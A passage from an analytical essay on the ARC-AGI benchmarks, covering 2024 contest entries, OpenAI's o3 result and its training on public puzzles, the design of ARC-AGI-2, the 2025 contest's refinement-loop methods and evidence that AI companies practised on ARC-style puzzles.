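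It is striking that an alignment researcher published this method, but Mitchell doesn't report his reasons, and they can't be inferred from his profession. Someone worried about AI might release such a method because they think it is harmless or want people to see what existing models can already do. In either case, they could still accept the argument for withholding a real missing ingredient.

### Berman's generations of programs

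In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman explains that he started his attempt after reading Greenblatt's post. He reused one of Greenblatt's prompts with a few changes, but switched to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 14% on the semi-private tasks by itself, and spread the corrections over several rounds.

His system treats programs a little like animals under selective breeding:

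1. Claude writes a first generation of programs for the puzzle.
2. The system ranks them by how many examples they get completely right, and then by how many individual cells they get right.
3. It shows Claude the best programs, along with their mistakes, and asks for improved versions.
4. It repeats this for up to four generations, or until a program gets all the examples right. The two best programs then produce the two attempts.

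Using only the highest-scoring programs as parents can discard useful ones. Suppose that 30 programs solve the first two examples and one other program solves only the third. If the system keeps the ten highest scorers, it loses the only program that solved the third example. Berman therefore also used what he called pooling, in which he gave Claude several parents at once, including at least one that solved each example, if one existed.

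He compared one generation of 200 programs with four generations of 50 on 60 training tasks. The single generation solved 42 tasks and the four generations solved 45, which he took as confirmation that evolution helps. Luck could easily account for a difference of three tasks. Somewhat better evidence is that the later generations produced 19 of the 45 solutions, including most of those the single generation missed.

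The final system wrote up to 500 programs per puzzle, and the leaderboard's rules allowed entrants to spend about $20 per puzzle on commercial models. Evolutionary search is an old technique, so here too the prize encouraged a new combination of techniques more than a new idea. Like Greenblatt's method, the system broadly matched the founders' remedy.

Berman doubted it would lead to AGI. ARC puzzles come with examples, so a computer can check a guess immediately, but most real questions don't. A model trained to check guesses has the same weaknesses as the model that made them. He suspected a new architecture might be necessary.

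He still told his readers what he would try next, which was to train Claude on 10,000 varied and correct chains of reasoning. He saw a "reasonable chance" that this would solve ARC, and pointed out that his own program could generate many of the chains. A frontier lab would have learned little from this, since OpenAI had already released o1. o3 beat his record two weeks later, as he recalls in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, which describes his return to the test in 2025 with rules written in English instead of Python.

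Berman earned no prize money for his 2024 record because the leaderboard he entered didn't offer any. He published his code on the site of his startup, which connected customers with engineers, so the attention may have been very valuable to him.

### The top score that won nothing

MindsAI, by contrast, did not release its code. The team had led the leaderboard since before the launch, and in the sixth week ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 3* congratulated it on reaching 41%, the first score above 40% in the history of the test. The team had explained some of its method in a recent podcast interview, and Mitchell wrote that the remaining details would come out eventually, since contestants had to release their code. MindsAI gave up the prize instead.

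ARC Prize attributed the team's decision not to share its method to incentives that didn't suit well-funded startups, though the team may have had other reasons. On the figures alone, the team gave up $25,000 by keeping its method private, which is not much for a company that believes the method is valuable.

Cole and Osman finally described the system in June 2025, in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*. It resembles the other systems that use test-time training, but they built it on an older kind of language model that processes the whole puzzle at once, whereas most models work from left to right and can't use what comes later. They also updated all of the model's weights for each puzzle, not just an adapter. They found that training on computer code helped more than training on ordinary language, and that the examples in a practice puzzle should contain enough information to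 determine the rule, because otherwise the model may memorise a guess about what is missing.

On the private set, their main model scored 5% by itself, 13% when it voted over altered copies and 39% with test-time training as well. A larger model with about a tenth of the preparation scored 10% and 18% at the first two stages, but only 26% at the last. So adapting to a new puzzle worked best in a model that had already practised heavily on similar ones. Cole and Osman argue that this practice teaches useful habits, such as a preference for simple rules, rather than memorised solutions. They may be right, but a model that needs this much practice is still far from the efficient learner that Chollet had in mind.

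MindsAI gives its best 2024 score as 58%, slightly above the 55.5% in the official results. By either figure, the ARChitects came within a few puzzles of MindsAI without seeing its code, so keeping the code private can't have held them back much, at least on this test. People had already learned from the podcast what to try, and that seems to have been the valuable part.

But the podcast interviews also misled Mitchell about how the model worked. It produced the output grid directly, while she thought it wrote a program to solve each puzzle. Cole and Osman say that writing programs had worked less well in their early trials. A reader who followed her account would have got the main idea right but might have spent weeks on the less successful method.

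MindsAI also lost some credit by keeping its method secret. Cole and Osman describe the MIT work as a replication of their method and say that Cornell built on it too. Li and colleagues cite MindsAI, but they had only a podcast episode to cite. Akyürek and colleagues trace test-time training to earlier academic work, and their references don't include MindsAI. Because MindsAI published no paper until 2025, outsiders can't easily tell how much the MIT team took from its work.

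The following year, ARC Prize (2025) listed MindsAI in third place on ARC-AGI-2, this time with its code and a paper. In 2024, whatever its motives, MindsAI had talked freely about its idea and kept back the code, which is roughly the opposite of what the withholding argument recommends.

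## December 2024: OpenAI's o3 and how much it owed to the benchmark

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, the last of 12 days of product announcements. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, joined OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its head of research Mark Chen on a livestream to report a score of 87.5%. Some people immediately asked whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, as Goldman reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* (2024).

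### What ARC Prize measured

ARC Prize ran o3 on the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks. OpenAI asked for two settings, one in which o3 made 6 separate attempts (or samples) at each puzzle and one in which it made 1,024. Melanie Mitchell, writing the next day in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), understood that OpenAI then submitted the most common answer.

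The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with the costs now listed on that page. Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens | Total cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 | $27 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 | $4,560 |
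| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $66,772 | $167 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 | $1,900 |

ARC Prize has revised the costs twice, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3 or set a price for it. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted a cost of $6,677 for the cheaper public run, or about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of OpenAI's o1-pro, which was ten times as high. At that price, the cheaper semi-private run would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit for the public leaderboard. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. The table lists $66,772 for the cheaper public run, but the new price would give about $8,900, so ARC Prize probably forgot to update that row. All these figures estimate what a customer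 would have paid, and OpenAI's own costs may have been quite different.

The cheaper run was already a large advance. The best previous score on the semi-private tasks was Jeremy Berman's 53.6%, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, had scored 18%. ARC Prize estimated that the expensive run used about 172 times as much computation. It solved 12 more puzzles, at an extra cost of roughly $38,000 each, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. With only 100 tasks, luck can easily move a score by three points, so 87.5% is not clearly above the 85% threshold.

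OpenAI did little to help o3 with the format. Ryan Greenblatt had needed a prompt of about 50 pages for GPT-4o, whereas o3's prompt began with a simple instruction to find the common rule that turns an input grid into an output grid. Kamradt's first thought on seeing it was "That's it?", according to *o3, Oh My*, the blogger thezvi's collection of reactions to the announcement.

Even with 1,024 attempts, o3 failed 34 of the public tasks, some of which are easy for people. One requires drawing lines between single blue squares and coloring blue every rectangle that a line crosses. Willison found the rule obvious and was reassured that he could still solve a task that thousands of dollars' worth of computing could not.

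ARC-AGI-1 was also close to being solved without o3. Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's report, mentioned that a large ensemble of the contest's low-compute programs could by then score 81% on the private set. He didn't explain how the ensemble chose between its members' answers, so this figure may overstate how well the contestants did.

### Chollet's explanation

Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough and wrote, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." He didn't think any amount of computing power could have brought GPT-4 to o3's level.

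Chollet thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs, learned from human writing, that a prompt can fetch and run. Solving a new puzzle requires combining old pieces into a new program, and he thought that language models couldn't do this until OpenAI built its o series.

OpenAI hadn't disclosed how o3 worked, so Chollet could only speculate. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought while a second model scores how promising each one is. On the cross-and-corner puzzle from the first section, the second model would give a low score to a chain that put a cross of 7s around every coloured cell, and the search would go back and try another rule. The successful chain is in effect a program written in English. Chollet compared the process to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that plays board games by using a neural network to guide its search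 through possible moves.

If Chollet was right, o3 did much of what he and Knoop had recommended in October, when they proposed using a neural network to guide a search over programs. But he saw two differences. First, he thought o3 searched over instructions in English, which only a language model can carry out, and another model then has to judge whether they worked. That judgement might fail on puzzles unlike anything in its training, whereas a computer can run a Python program on an example and check the result cell by cell. Second, he believed o3 relied on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled, while AlphaZero could learn a game by itself.

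The second difference is doubtful. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) had described OpenAI as generating many artificial chains of thought and training o1 on them by reinforcement learning. ARC Prize guessed that OpenAI rewarded the model automatically in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so experts would have much less to label.

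Others doubted that o3 ran a search at all. Mitchell quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought o1 and o3 might be "just the forward passes from one language model", meaning that each writes one token after another. Nat McAleese of OpenAI similarly described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and said that o3 came from doing more of that training.

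Chollet's best evidence was that a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens, which he attributed to a search through an enormous number of paths. But the number of samples already accounts for this. On the semi-private tasks, each attempt averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so 1,024 attempts come to 57 million tokens. The expensive run made more attempts at each puzzle, of about the same length. Each attempt could still have included a search, but the token counts don't show one. McAleese's simpler account seems more likely to be right, since he was in a position to know.

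### What OpenAI took from ARC

OpenAI trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of its 400 easy puzzles. ARC Prize disclosed this in its report, but nobody mentioned it on the livestream.

The training broke no rules. Chollet had published those puzzles for developers to practise on, and contestants had gone much further. The Cornell-led group, for example, had generated 400,000 practice puzzles. But it is unfair to compare o3 directly with commercial models that may have had no such practice. The forum post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* argued that the test was valuable because current AI can't learn new tasks from little data, and that a model trained on ARC hadn't shown it could do this.

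OpenAI's staff gave different impressions of how much they had aimed at the test. After Kamradt announced the score, an executive beside him, probably Chen, called ARC "a benchmark that we've been targeting" and said it had been on their minds for a very long time. A colleague, probably Altman, immediately qualified this. Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, an automatic transcript of the livestream, is garbled at this point, but he seems to have said that OpenAI did target the benchmark but hadn't done any work specifically for it. The transcript doesn't identify the speakers, but the first was probably Chen because, according to Willison's live blog, he introduced Kamradt.

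OpenAI's Rythm Garg wrote on social media that ARC puzzles were "a tiny fraction" of o3's training data and that the final model had no extra training for the test. Emmett Shear asked whether anyone on the team had been thinking about ARC-like problems while designing and training o3. Garg replied that they hadn't, and that people at OpenAI saw ARC as one of many well-designed tests.

These statements can be reconciled, because a company can follow a test for years and add its practice puzzles to the training data without designing a model around it. Still, somebody at OpenAI chose to include 300 puzzles and leave out 100, so at least one person there was presumably thinking about ARC, even if most of the team wasn't. Developers often hold back data this way to check a model's progress, though OpenAI hasn't explained its reasons.

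The results on other tests are better evidence that OpenAI didn't build o3 for ARC, because training on three hundred coloured-grid puzzles can't have produced them. According to Chen, o3 scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished, extremely hard mathematics problems on which every earlier model had scored below 2%. It also scored 96.7% on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, up from 83.3% for o1.

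### Where the method came from

OpenAI might have learned something from Chollet's ideas as well as from his puzzles. The case that the 2019 paper influenced OpenAI is different from the case that the June 2024 prize did.

| Date | Event | Relative to the 2019 paper | Relative to the June 2024 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AlphaGo, which combines neural networks with search, beats a champion at Go | 3 years before | 8 years before |
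| June 2023 | Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind is adding AlphaGo's techniques to a language model | About 4 years after | 1 year before |
| June 2024 | Patel describes to Chollet a plan to train chains of thought with reinforcement learning | About 5 years after | Same day |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | About 5 years after | 3 months after |
| December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 | About 5 years after | 6 months after |

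The prize almost certainly launched too late for OpenAI to have got the method from it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September, only three months after the prize launched, and had presumably spent part of that time on safety testing. By McAleese's account, o3 came from more of the same training. The contestants' main papers came out after o1-preview, so OpenAI can't have learned its basic approach from them, although it could have picked up smaller ideas.

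People were also discussing the basic approach before the contest had produced anything. Patel's friends were already proposing it by launch day. Chollet traced o3's presumed search back to Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and had hinted at the idea in June 2023. In *Google DeepMind’s CEO Says Its Next Algorithm Will Eclipse ChatGPT* (2023), a Wired article, Hassabis said his engineers would combine a language model with techniques from AlphaGo to give their Gemini system abilities such as planning. A leading laboratory had therefore thought of the combination a year before anyone could compete for the prize, though this doesn't show that OpenAI was doing the same.

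The dates can't rule out the 2019 paper as an influence in the same way. Chen's remark that ARC had been on people's minds for a very long time suggests they knew the paper long before 2024, and it may have helped persuade some of them that adapting to new problems was worth working on. But the paper's proposed remedy was a hand-designed language for grids and a search over short programs, with only a small part for learning. o3 depends on a vast amount of learning and, as far as anyone has disclosed, has no such language. Using a neural network to guide a search was also well established by 2019, because AlphaGo had made the idea famous three years earlier.

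The paper gave OpenAI some practice puzzles and a test worth watching. It may also have motivated the company, though that is hard to trace. The prize mainly affected how OpenAI presented o3, by supplying a set of hidden puzzles, an independent organisation to verify the score and a large audience that already knew what 85% meant. Those were probably good reasons to spend so much computing power on the puzzles.

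### The o3 that people could use

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, in a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) calls the earlier version o3-preview. OpenAI said the released o3 could read images as well as text, was tuned for chat and other products, and could not be run with as much computing power as o3-preview had used. OpenAI also said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC, though ARC Prize thought the model had probably been exposed to some of the public puzzles.

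The same post describes o3-preview as trained on 75% of the "ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which would have to include many of the evaluation puzzles. The December report gives the figure as 75% of the public training set, which is more specific and more plausible.

On the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, the released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, it failed to return results for 7 tasks, which ARC Prize counted as wrong. Neither setting reached 3% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder test ARC Prize had launched in March 2025.

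ARC Prize couldn't get a usable score for o3 at the high setting because the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warned people not to report this as a score, because o3 tended to finish the easier puzzles first. In these tests, o3 generally used more tokens on wrong answers than on right ones. On puzzles that the medium setting could already solve, the high setting usually reached the same answer at greater cost.

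ARC Prize has never reported a test of o3-preview without the ARC training. Its December 2024 report, which it updated as late as December 2025, still says, "We have not yet tested the ARC-untrained model". The released o3 is a poor substitute for that model because OpenAI changed the training data, the computing power and the model itself at the same time.

Even so, the released o3's 53% roughly equals Berman's record from 2024, and o3 reached it without his generations of programs or any direct training on ARC. It is also nearly three times o1-preview's 18%. OpenAI's general training in reasoning therefore probably accounts for most of o3-preview's ability on these puzzles. The released model still scored about 23 points below o3-preview's cheaper run. The ARC training and the six attempts per puzzle may each explain some of that gap, but only OpenAI could separate their effects.

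### How the sceptics responded

Six months before o3 passed 80%, Chollet had doubted that a language model would reach that score within a year. After it did, he changed his mind about what OpenAI's models could do. He wrote that o3 "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm", meaning the inability to recombine knowledge while working on a problem.

But he also thought the result supported his older view that scaling wasn't enough, and concluded that "architecture is everything". He was right that making GPT-4 bigger had not solved ARC and that a different kind of training apparently had. But "architecture" is a strange word for that change if o3 is the same sort of network with more reinforcement learning. In that case, Patel's friends had been closer to right than Chollet about how hard it would be to add what was missing.

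In its September analysis of o1, ARC Prize granted that chains of thought helped a model adapt, but argued that o1 had only moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning. It predicted that systems like o1 would "still struggle" with problems that needed entirely new reasoning. It also calculated that a search in the style of Greenblatt's would have to generate over 100 million programs per puzzle to beat ARC. OpenAI then beat the 85% mark with 1,024 attempts per puzzle, using what its staff described as more of the same kind of training as o1's. The prediction looks wrong, unless most of the improvement came from the 300 practice puzzles, which the April results make unlikely.

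Chollet did not think o3 was AGI. It still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer make up tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. Noam Brown of OpenAI defended the founders against the charge of moving the goalposts, since they had always said that beating ARC wouldn't mean AGI. That is true, but Chollet's criterion is harder to satisfy than any fixed test, because people can always keep looking for a task that AI fails.

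By January 2026 the organisers had also restated what AI models lacked. *ARC Prize 2025* claims that the reasoning of the best models remains "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning it depends on how well their training covered the relevant knowledge. This is close to Chollet's complaint in 2019 that deep learning works only where the training data is dense, except that the systems can now reason within the areas they know.

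Some people instead questioned whether o3 was still a language model. Willison doubted that it "even qualifies as an LLM any more", because it did so much more than predict the next token. In a footnote, Mitchell called the word "model" a misnomer for a system that merely incorporates a language model. McAleese's description contradicts both of them. If o3 isn't a language model, people can still claim that language models can't reach general intelligence. But the claim is then much less reassuring, because a company that sells language models had added the extra part within a few months of the prize's launch.

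Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and one of the best-known critics of deep learning, remained unconvinced. The day after the announcement, he wrote in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect* that nothing in the presentation suggested OpenAI had solved the core problem he had been pointing out for decades. He also objected that a true AGI wouldn't need to train on ARC's training set. In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, he added that nobody could know how important the advance was until outsiders had examined the model.

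The released o3 scored lower in April. In *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, Marcus (2025) wrote that the failure to replicate "speaks volumes". He quoted Knoop's account of the tests at the high setting, which had cost more than $50,000, with fewer than half the tasks returning any result. Marcus was right that the public never got to test o3-preview. But OpenAI had said openly that the two models were different, so the lower score doesn't show that the December result was false, and ARC Prize had verified that result itself.

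Mitchell found o3's performance "quite amazing" but thought it violated the assumptions that had made ARC attractive to her, which were that a solver would need hardly any practice on such puzzles and little computation. She also wanted to know whether o3 understood the concepts behind its answers. She described a neural network that had learned to play the video game Breakout very well. When researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, the network's performance collapsed, so it had apparently never learned what a paddle was.

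She and her colleagues later tested o3 themselves, in *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities* (Beger, Fu and colleagues). They used puzzles from ConceptARC, a collection of simple tasks that each involve one concept, such as the difference between top and bottom, and checked the rule o3 stated as well as the grid it drew. In one example, o3 produced the correct grid from a rule that had nothing to do with top and bottom and that failed on two of the puzzle's own demonstrations. An ordinary ARC score would count that as a success, so o3's 87.5% could include similar cases. The researchers call the study preliminary, and one example doesn't establish how often this happens.

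Mikel Bober-Irizar, an AI researcher, suggested that much of the original gap might have had little to do with reasoning. Language models do far worse on larger grids, while people hardly notice the size. When he tested OpenAI's o1-mini on enlarged versions of ARC puzzles, it solved 80% fewer, even though the solutions were the same. He thought o3 was the first model that could reliably handle grids of the usual size as text. If so, earlier models may have failed many puzzles because they lost track of the cells, and part of o3's improvement came from handling the grids reliably. That would weaken Chollet's diagnosis and also make the improvement less impressive.

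The announcement was bad news for people who had hoped the gap would last. thezvi reports that one researcher, Xuan, was upset because she considered such systems unsafe by default and had hoped the laboratories wouldn't build them. Another, known as Davidad, warned against counting on AI companies' researchers not to be very smart. In his experience, if someone kept an idea private, somebody at a top laboratory would have the same idea by the next quarter, and somebody outside would publish it within a year or two. He still didn't think keeping ideas private was pointless.

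thezvi disagreed, at least about his own ideas, some of which he thought nobody else might ever have. But he also thought that people around MIRI had made a critical mistake in the 2010s by warning loudly about AI while keeping their technical ideas secret, because the ideas probably mattered little and the warnings attracted interest in building AI. The history of o3 fits Davidad's experience fairly well, since people at several companies seem to have been thinking along the same lines before the prize existed. But many well-funded researchers were already trying to make language models reason. An idea that nobody is looking for could stay undiscovered much longer.

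## 2025 to early 2026: a second published gap, ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after OpenAI announced o3. Work on it had begun in late 2021, according to the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), so it wasn't simply a response to o3. But ARC Prize (2025) said in the launch announcement that it had also studied how reasoning models fail and designed new puzzles around those failures.

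ARC-AGI-2 kept the same format of coloured grids, a few examples and two attempts, but its puzzles were harder. According to Vahdati and colleagues, most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning. ARC-AGI-2 tasks usually have larger grids, more objects and more ideas to combine. ARC Prize also removed from the evaluation sets every puzzle that an entry to the 2020 contest had solved, since brute force could evidently solve those.

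### What reasoning models still got wrong

ARC Prize named three weaknesses. One was treating a shape as a symbol, so that it stands for something else. In one public task, coloured rectangles with holes act as a key. The solver has to colour each of the other shapes like the rectangle with the same number of holes. A much smaller puzzle of this type, with digits for colours, might look like this:

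```
Key                    Shapes to colour      Answer
3 3 3    8 8 8 8 8     5 5 5    5 5 5 5      8 8 8    3 3 3 3
3 . 3    8 . 8 . 8     5 . 5    5 . . 5      8 . 8    3 . . 3
3 3 3    8 8 8 8 8     5 5 5    5 5 5 5      8 8 8    3 3 3 3
                       5 . 5                 8 . 8
                       5 5 5                 8 8 8
```

The tall shape has two holes, so it becomes 8. The wide shape has one hole, two cells across, so it becomes 3. A solver that matched shapes by width would get the tall one wrong, and a solver that counted empty cells would get the wide one wrong. ARC Prize found that models working on the real task checked for symmetry and tried mirroring, but never treated the rectangles as symbols with a meaning.

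Models could reliably find and apply one rule at a time, but they also struggled to combine rules. In one task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. In another, the solver places objects one after another, and the position of each depends on where the last one went.

The remaining weakness was applying a rule differently in different contexts. In one task, the solver must pull out shapes and stack them at the side of the grid, but a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline determines which side. A model might work out that the shapes should be stacked but miss the cue.

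This diagnosis is more specific than the one Chollet published in 2019. It still doesn't identify what to change in a model, but a developer could use it to decide what sort of practice puzzles to write. None of the companies has said whether it used the list that way.

### Testing the puzzles on people

The organisers had never properly measured human performance on ARC-AGI-1's hidden puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, they brought participants into a conference room, up to 34 at once, and paid them $115 to $150 for 90 minutes plus $5 for each puzzle solved. Chollet and colleagues recorded 407 people making 13,405 attempts at test grids. They got 62% right, typically in a little over two minutes. Their scores had no clear relationship with their jobs or experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles.

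ARC Prize can claim a score of "100%" for people because it kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), ARC Prize's summary of the technical paper, mentions that the rejected puzzles could form an "Extreme" version of the test. According to the launch announcement, the average tester scored 60%, well below the 85% needed for the grand prize.

The organisers also used these results to balance the public, semi-private and private sets, so that people's average accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. This largely removed the doubt, present with ARC-AGI-1, about whether a lower score on the hidden puzzles meant overfitting or just harder puzzles. It also made the public puzzles better practice for the hidden ones.

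AI systems first scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025 the released o3 scored 3.0% at its medium setting, slightly above ARC Prize's April figure. The winning system from the 2024 contest scored 2.5%, and the brute-force program that won in 2020 scored 1.6%. Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5% as noise, so these early results didn't show that o3 was better than the 2020 program, which did no learning. ARC Prize estimated that o3-preview, the version OpenAI had shown in December, might reach 15% to 20% at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle.

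### The second year of the contest

The 2025 contest ran from 26 March to 3 November and offered a grand prize of $700,000. The *ARC Prize 2025* competition page lists "Accelerate the discovery of AGI" as one of its goals. Each program had 12 hours on four graphics processors, about $50 worth of computing, to attempt 240 hidden puzzles without an internet connection.

*ARC Prize 2025*, the organisers' report, counts 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, about as many as the year before. No team came near 85%. The NVARC team from the chip maker NVIDIA won with 24.03%, at about $0.20 per puzzle. The ARChitects scored 16.53% and MindsAI 12.64%, and no other team reached 7%.

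NVARC started from the test-time training system that the ARChitects published in 2024. The team improved it by training a 4-billion-parameter model on many artificial puzzles, and ARC Prize says they combined it with components based on another contestant's very small network. The rule that winners must publish worked as the founders intended, since the next winner built on the last one's code. But the team that benefited most came from one of the richest companies in AI rather than a university or a startup.

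The ARChitects switched to a masked-diffusion model, a language model that can fill in blanks anywhere in the grid and revise its answer. Their 2024 model had to write the grid from beginning to end.

The organisers received 90 papers, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and gave the main awards to systems notable more for their unusual approaches than for their scores. SOAR, which won second prize, uses a language model to search for programs, then trains the model on the record of that search to improve its next search. It reached up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-designed language for grids or a collection of solutions to learn from.

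CompressARC, which won third prize, has only 76,000 parameters. It starts with random weights for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle, searching for the shortest description of the examples. Each puzzle takes about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, a strong result given how little data it trains on. It scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2, which counts as noise by the organisers' standard.

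### How a refinement loop works

*ARC Prize 2025* calls the refinement loop the defining theme of the year. A refinement loop repeatedly improves a candidate solution to one puzzle, using some signal of what is wrong with it. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won first prize for papers. It runs the whole loop in a network of 7 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of the model the ARChitects used in 2024.

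TRM works with the puzzle, its current answer and a set of numbers that serve as scratch paper. It goes through these steps:

1. It starts with a rough answer and some initial scratch numbers.
2. It updates the scratch numbers several times. Each update takes into account the puzzle, the current answer and the previous scratch numbers.
3. It uses the new scratch numbers to revise the answer.
4. It goes back to step 2, for up to 16 rounds.

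On the cross-and-corner puzzle from the first section, an early answer might put 7s around the 1 but leave the corners of the 2s empty, and a later round could add the missing 4s. During training, a program compares the answer from each round with the correct one and adjusts TRM's network so that later rounds do better. On a hidden puzzle, no correct answer is available, so the network has to rely on what it learned about spotting its own mistakes.

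TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Jolicoeur-Martineau published the TRM paper in October 2025, and by the 3 November deadline, NVARC's researchers had put parts based on TRM into their winning entry.

Other loops improve programs that a person can read. Jeremy Berman's first system evolved Python programs, and his second evolves rules written in English. A system by E. Pang uses Python and saves useful pieces of programs in a library to guide the search.

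The organisers use the term "refinement loop" very broadly. They include test-time training, as well as a reasoning model that detects a mistake in its chain of thought and tries again. By that definition, nearly every method that had done well since 2023 was a refinement loop, including Berman's and Ryan Greenblatt's systems from 2024. The term describes what successful methods have in common, but the loop was probably not discovered in 2025.

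The highest score of the contest season came from Poetiq, a company that published a harness for running Google's commercial model Gemini 3 Pro through repeated rounds of refinement. ARC Prize verified that the harness raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. Poetiq reported similar scores with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle. The organisers expected AI companies to build refinement loops like this into their own products.

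### From 3% to 92.5%

Unlike the contestants, the AI companies had no $50 limit per run, and their scores rose much faster. All the scores below are for the semi-private set.

| Reported | System | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, medium setting | 3.0% | – |
| December 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking | 17.6% | – |
| December 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
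| December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.9% | – |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
| February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | – |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | – |

In the same month that ARC Prize announced the score for Poetiq's harness, GPT-5.2 almost matched that score without outside help. Two months later, Deep Think scored far above the average human tester and within half a point of the grand prize threshold, though it couldn't enter the contest.

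Google describes Deep Think as a specialised reasoning mode. *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google's announcement of the February version, says the company updated the mode in partnership with scientists but doesn't say what changed. Longer reasoning was probably part of the change. An earlier version of Deep Think used 138,000 reasoning tokens to solve one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96, which also shows how much of the extra reasoning can be unnecessary.

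Within months, smaller models reached scores that had recently led the field. ARC Prize lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B at 42.4% in August 2026, higher than the score that made Claude Opus 4.5 the top commercial model in December 2025.

### Signs that the companies practised for it

By the end of 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had all reported ARC scores in their model cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Google made ARC-AGI-2 one of four headline results for Deep Think. OpenAI's o3 had been a special demonstration in 2024, but ARC scores were now a normal part of model announcements. This shows that the companies cared about the result, but it is only weak evidence that they trained for it, because they report scores on many tests.

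The organisers found more direct evidence in Deep Think's reasoning. A model receives an ARC puzzle as rows of digits, and the colours exist only in the pictures people see. ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but Deep Think wrote, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Those are the correct ARC colours for 3 and 6. The convention is arbitrary and can't be worked out from the puzzle, so the model must have learned it in training.

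That proves Deep Think recognised the format, but not that Google deliberately trained it on ARC puzzles. The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have been online since 2019, along with pictures, code and discussion, so a model trained on much of the web would probably learn the colours anyway. The organisers also published this example in December 2025, so it comes from an earlier version than the one that scored 84.6%.

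The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper for the next test, describes how a company could practise on a huge scale:

1. Ask a model to invent new puzzles in the style of ARC.
2. Have it solve them, writing out its reasoning.
3. Check the solutions automatically.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and start again with the improved model.

If a model had trained on millions of puzzles, few hidden ones would be very different from anything it had seen. The organisers believe that frontier models got this kind of dense practice on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". They don't cite an admission by any company, and they say they can't tell how much it helped. But their belief is plausible, because contestants had been openly using artificial puzzles since 2024. The contest also required winners to publish,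 so every company could see how to make good ones.

ARC Prize had made the public and hidden puzzles as similar as possible in difficulty and style, so that scores on one set would predict scores on the other. *ARC-AGI-3* now identifies that similarity as a weakness, because a model can do well on the hidden puzzles by practising on many puzzles that resemble the public ones.

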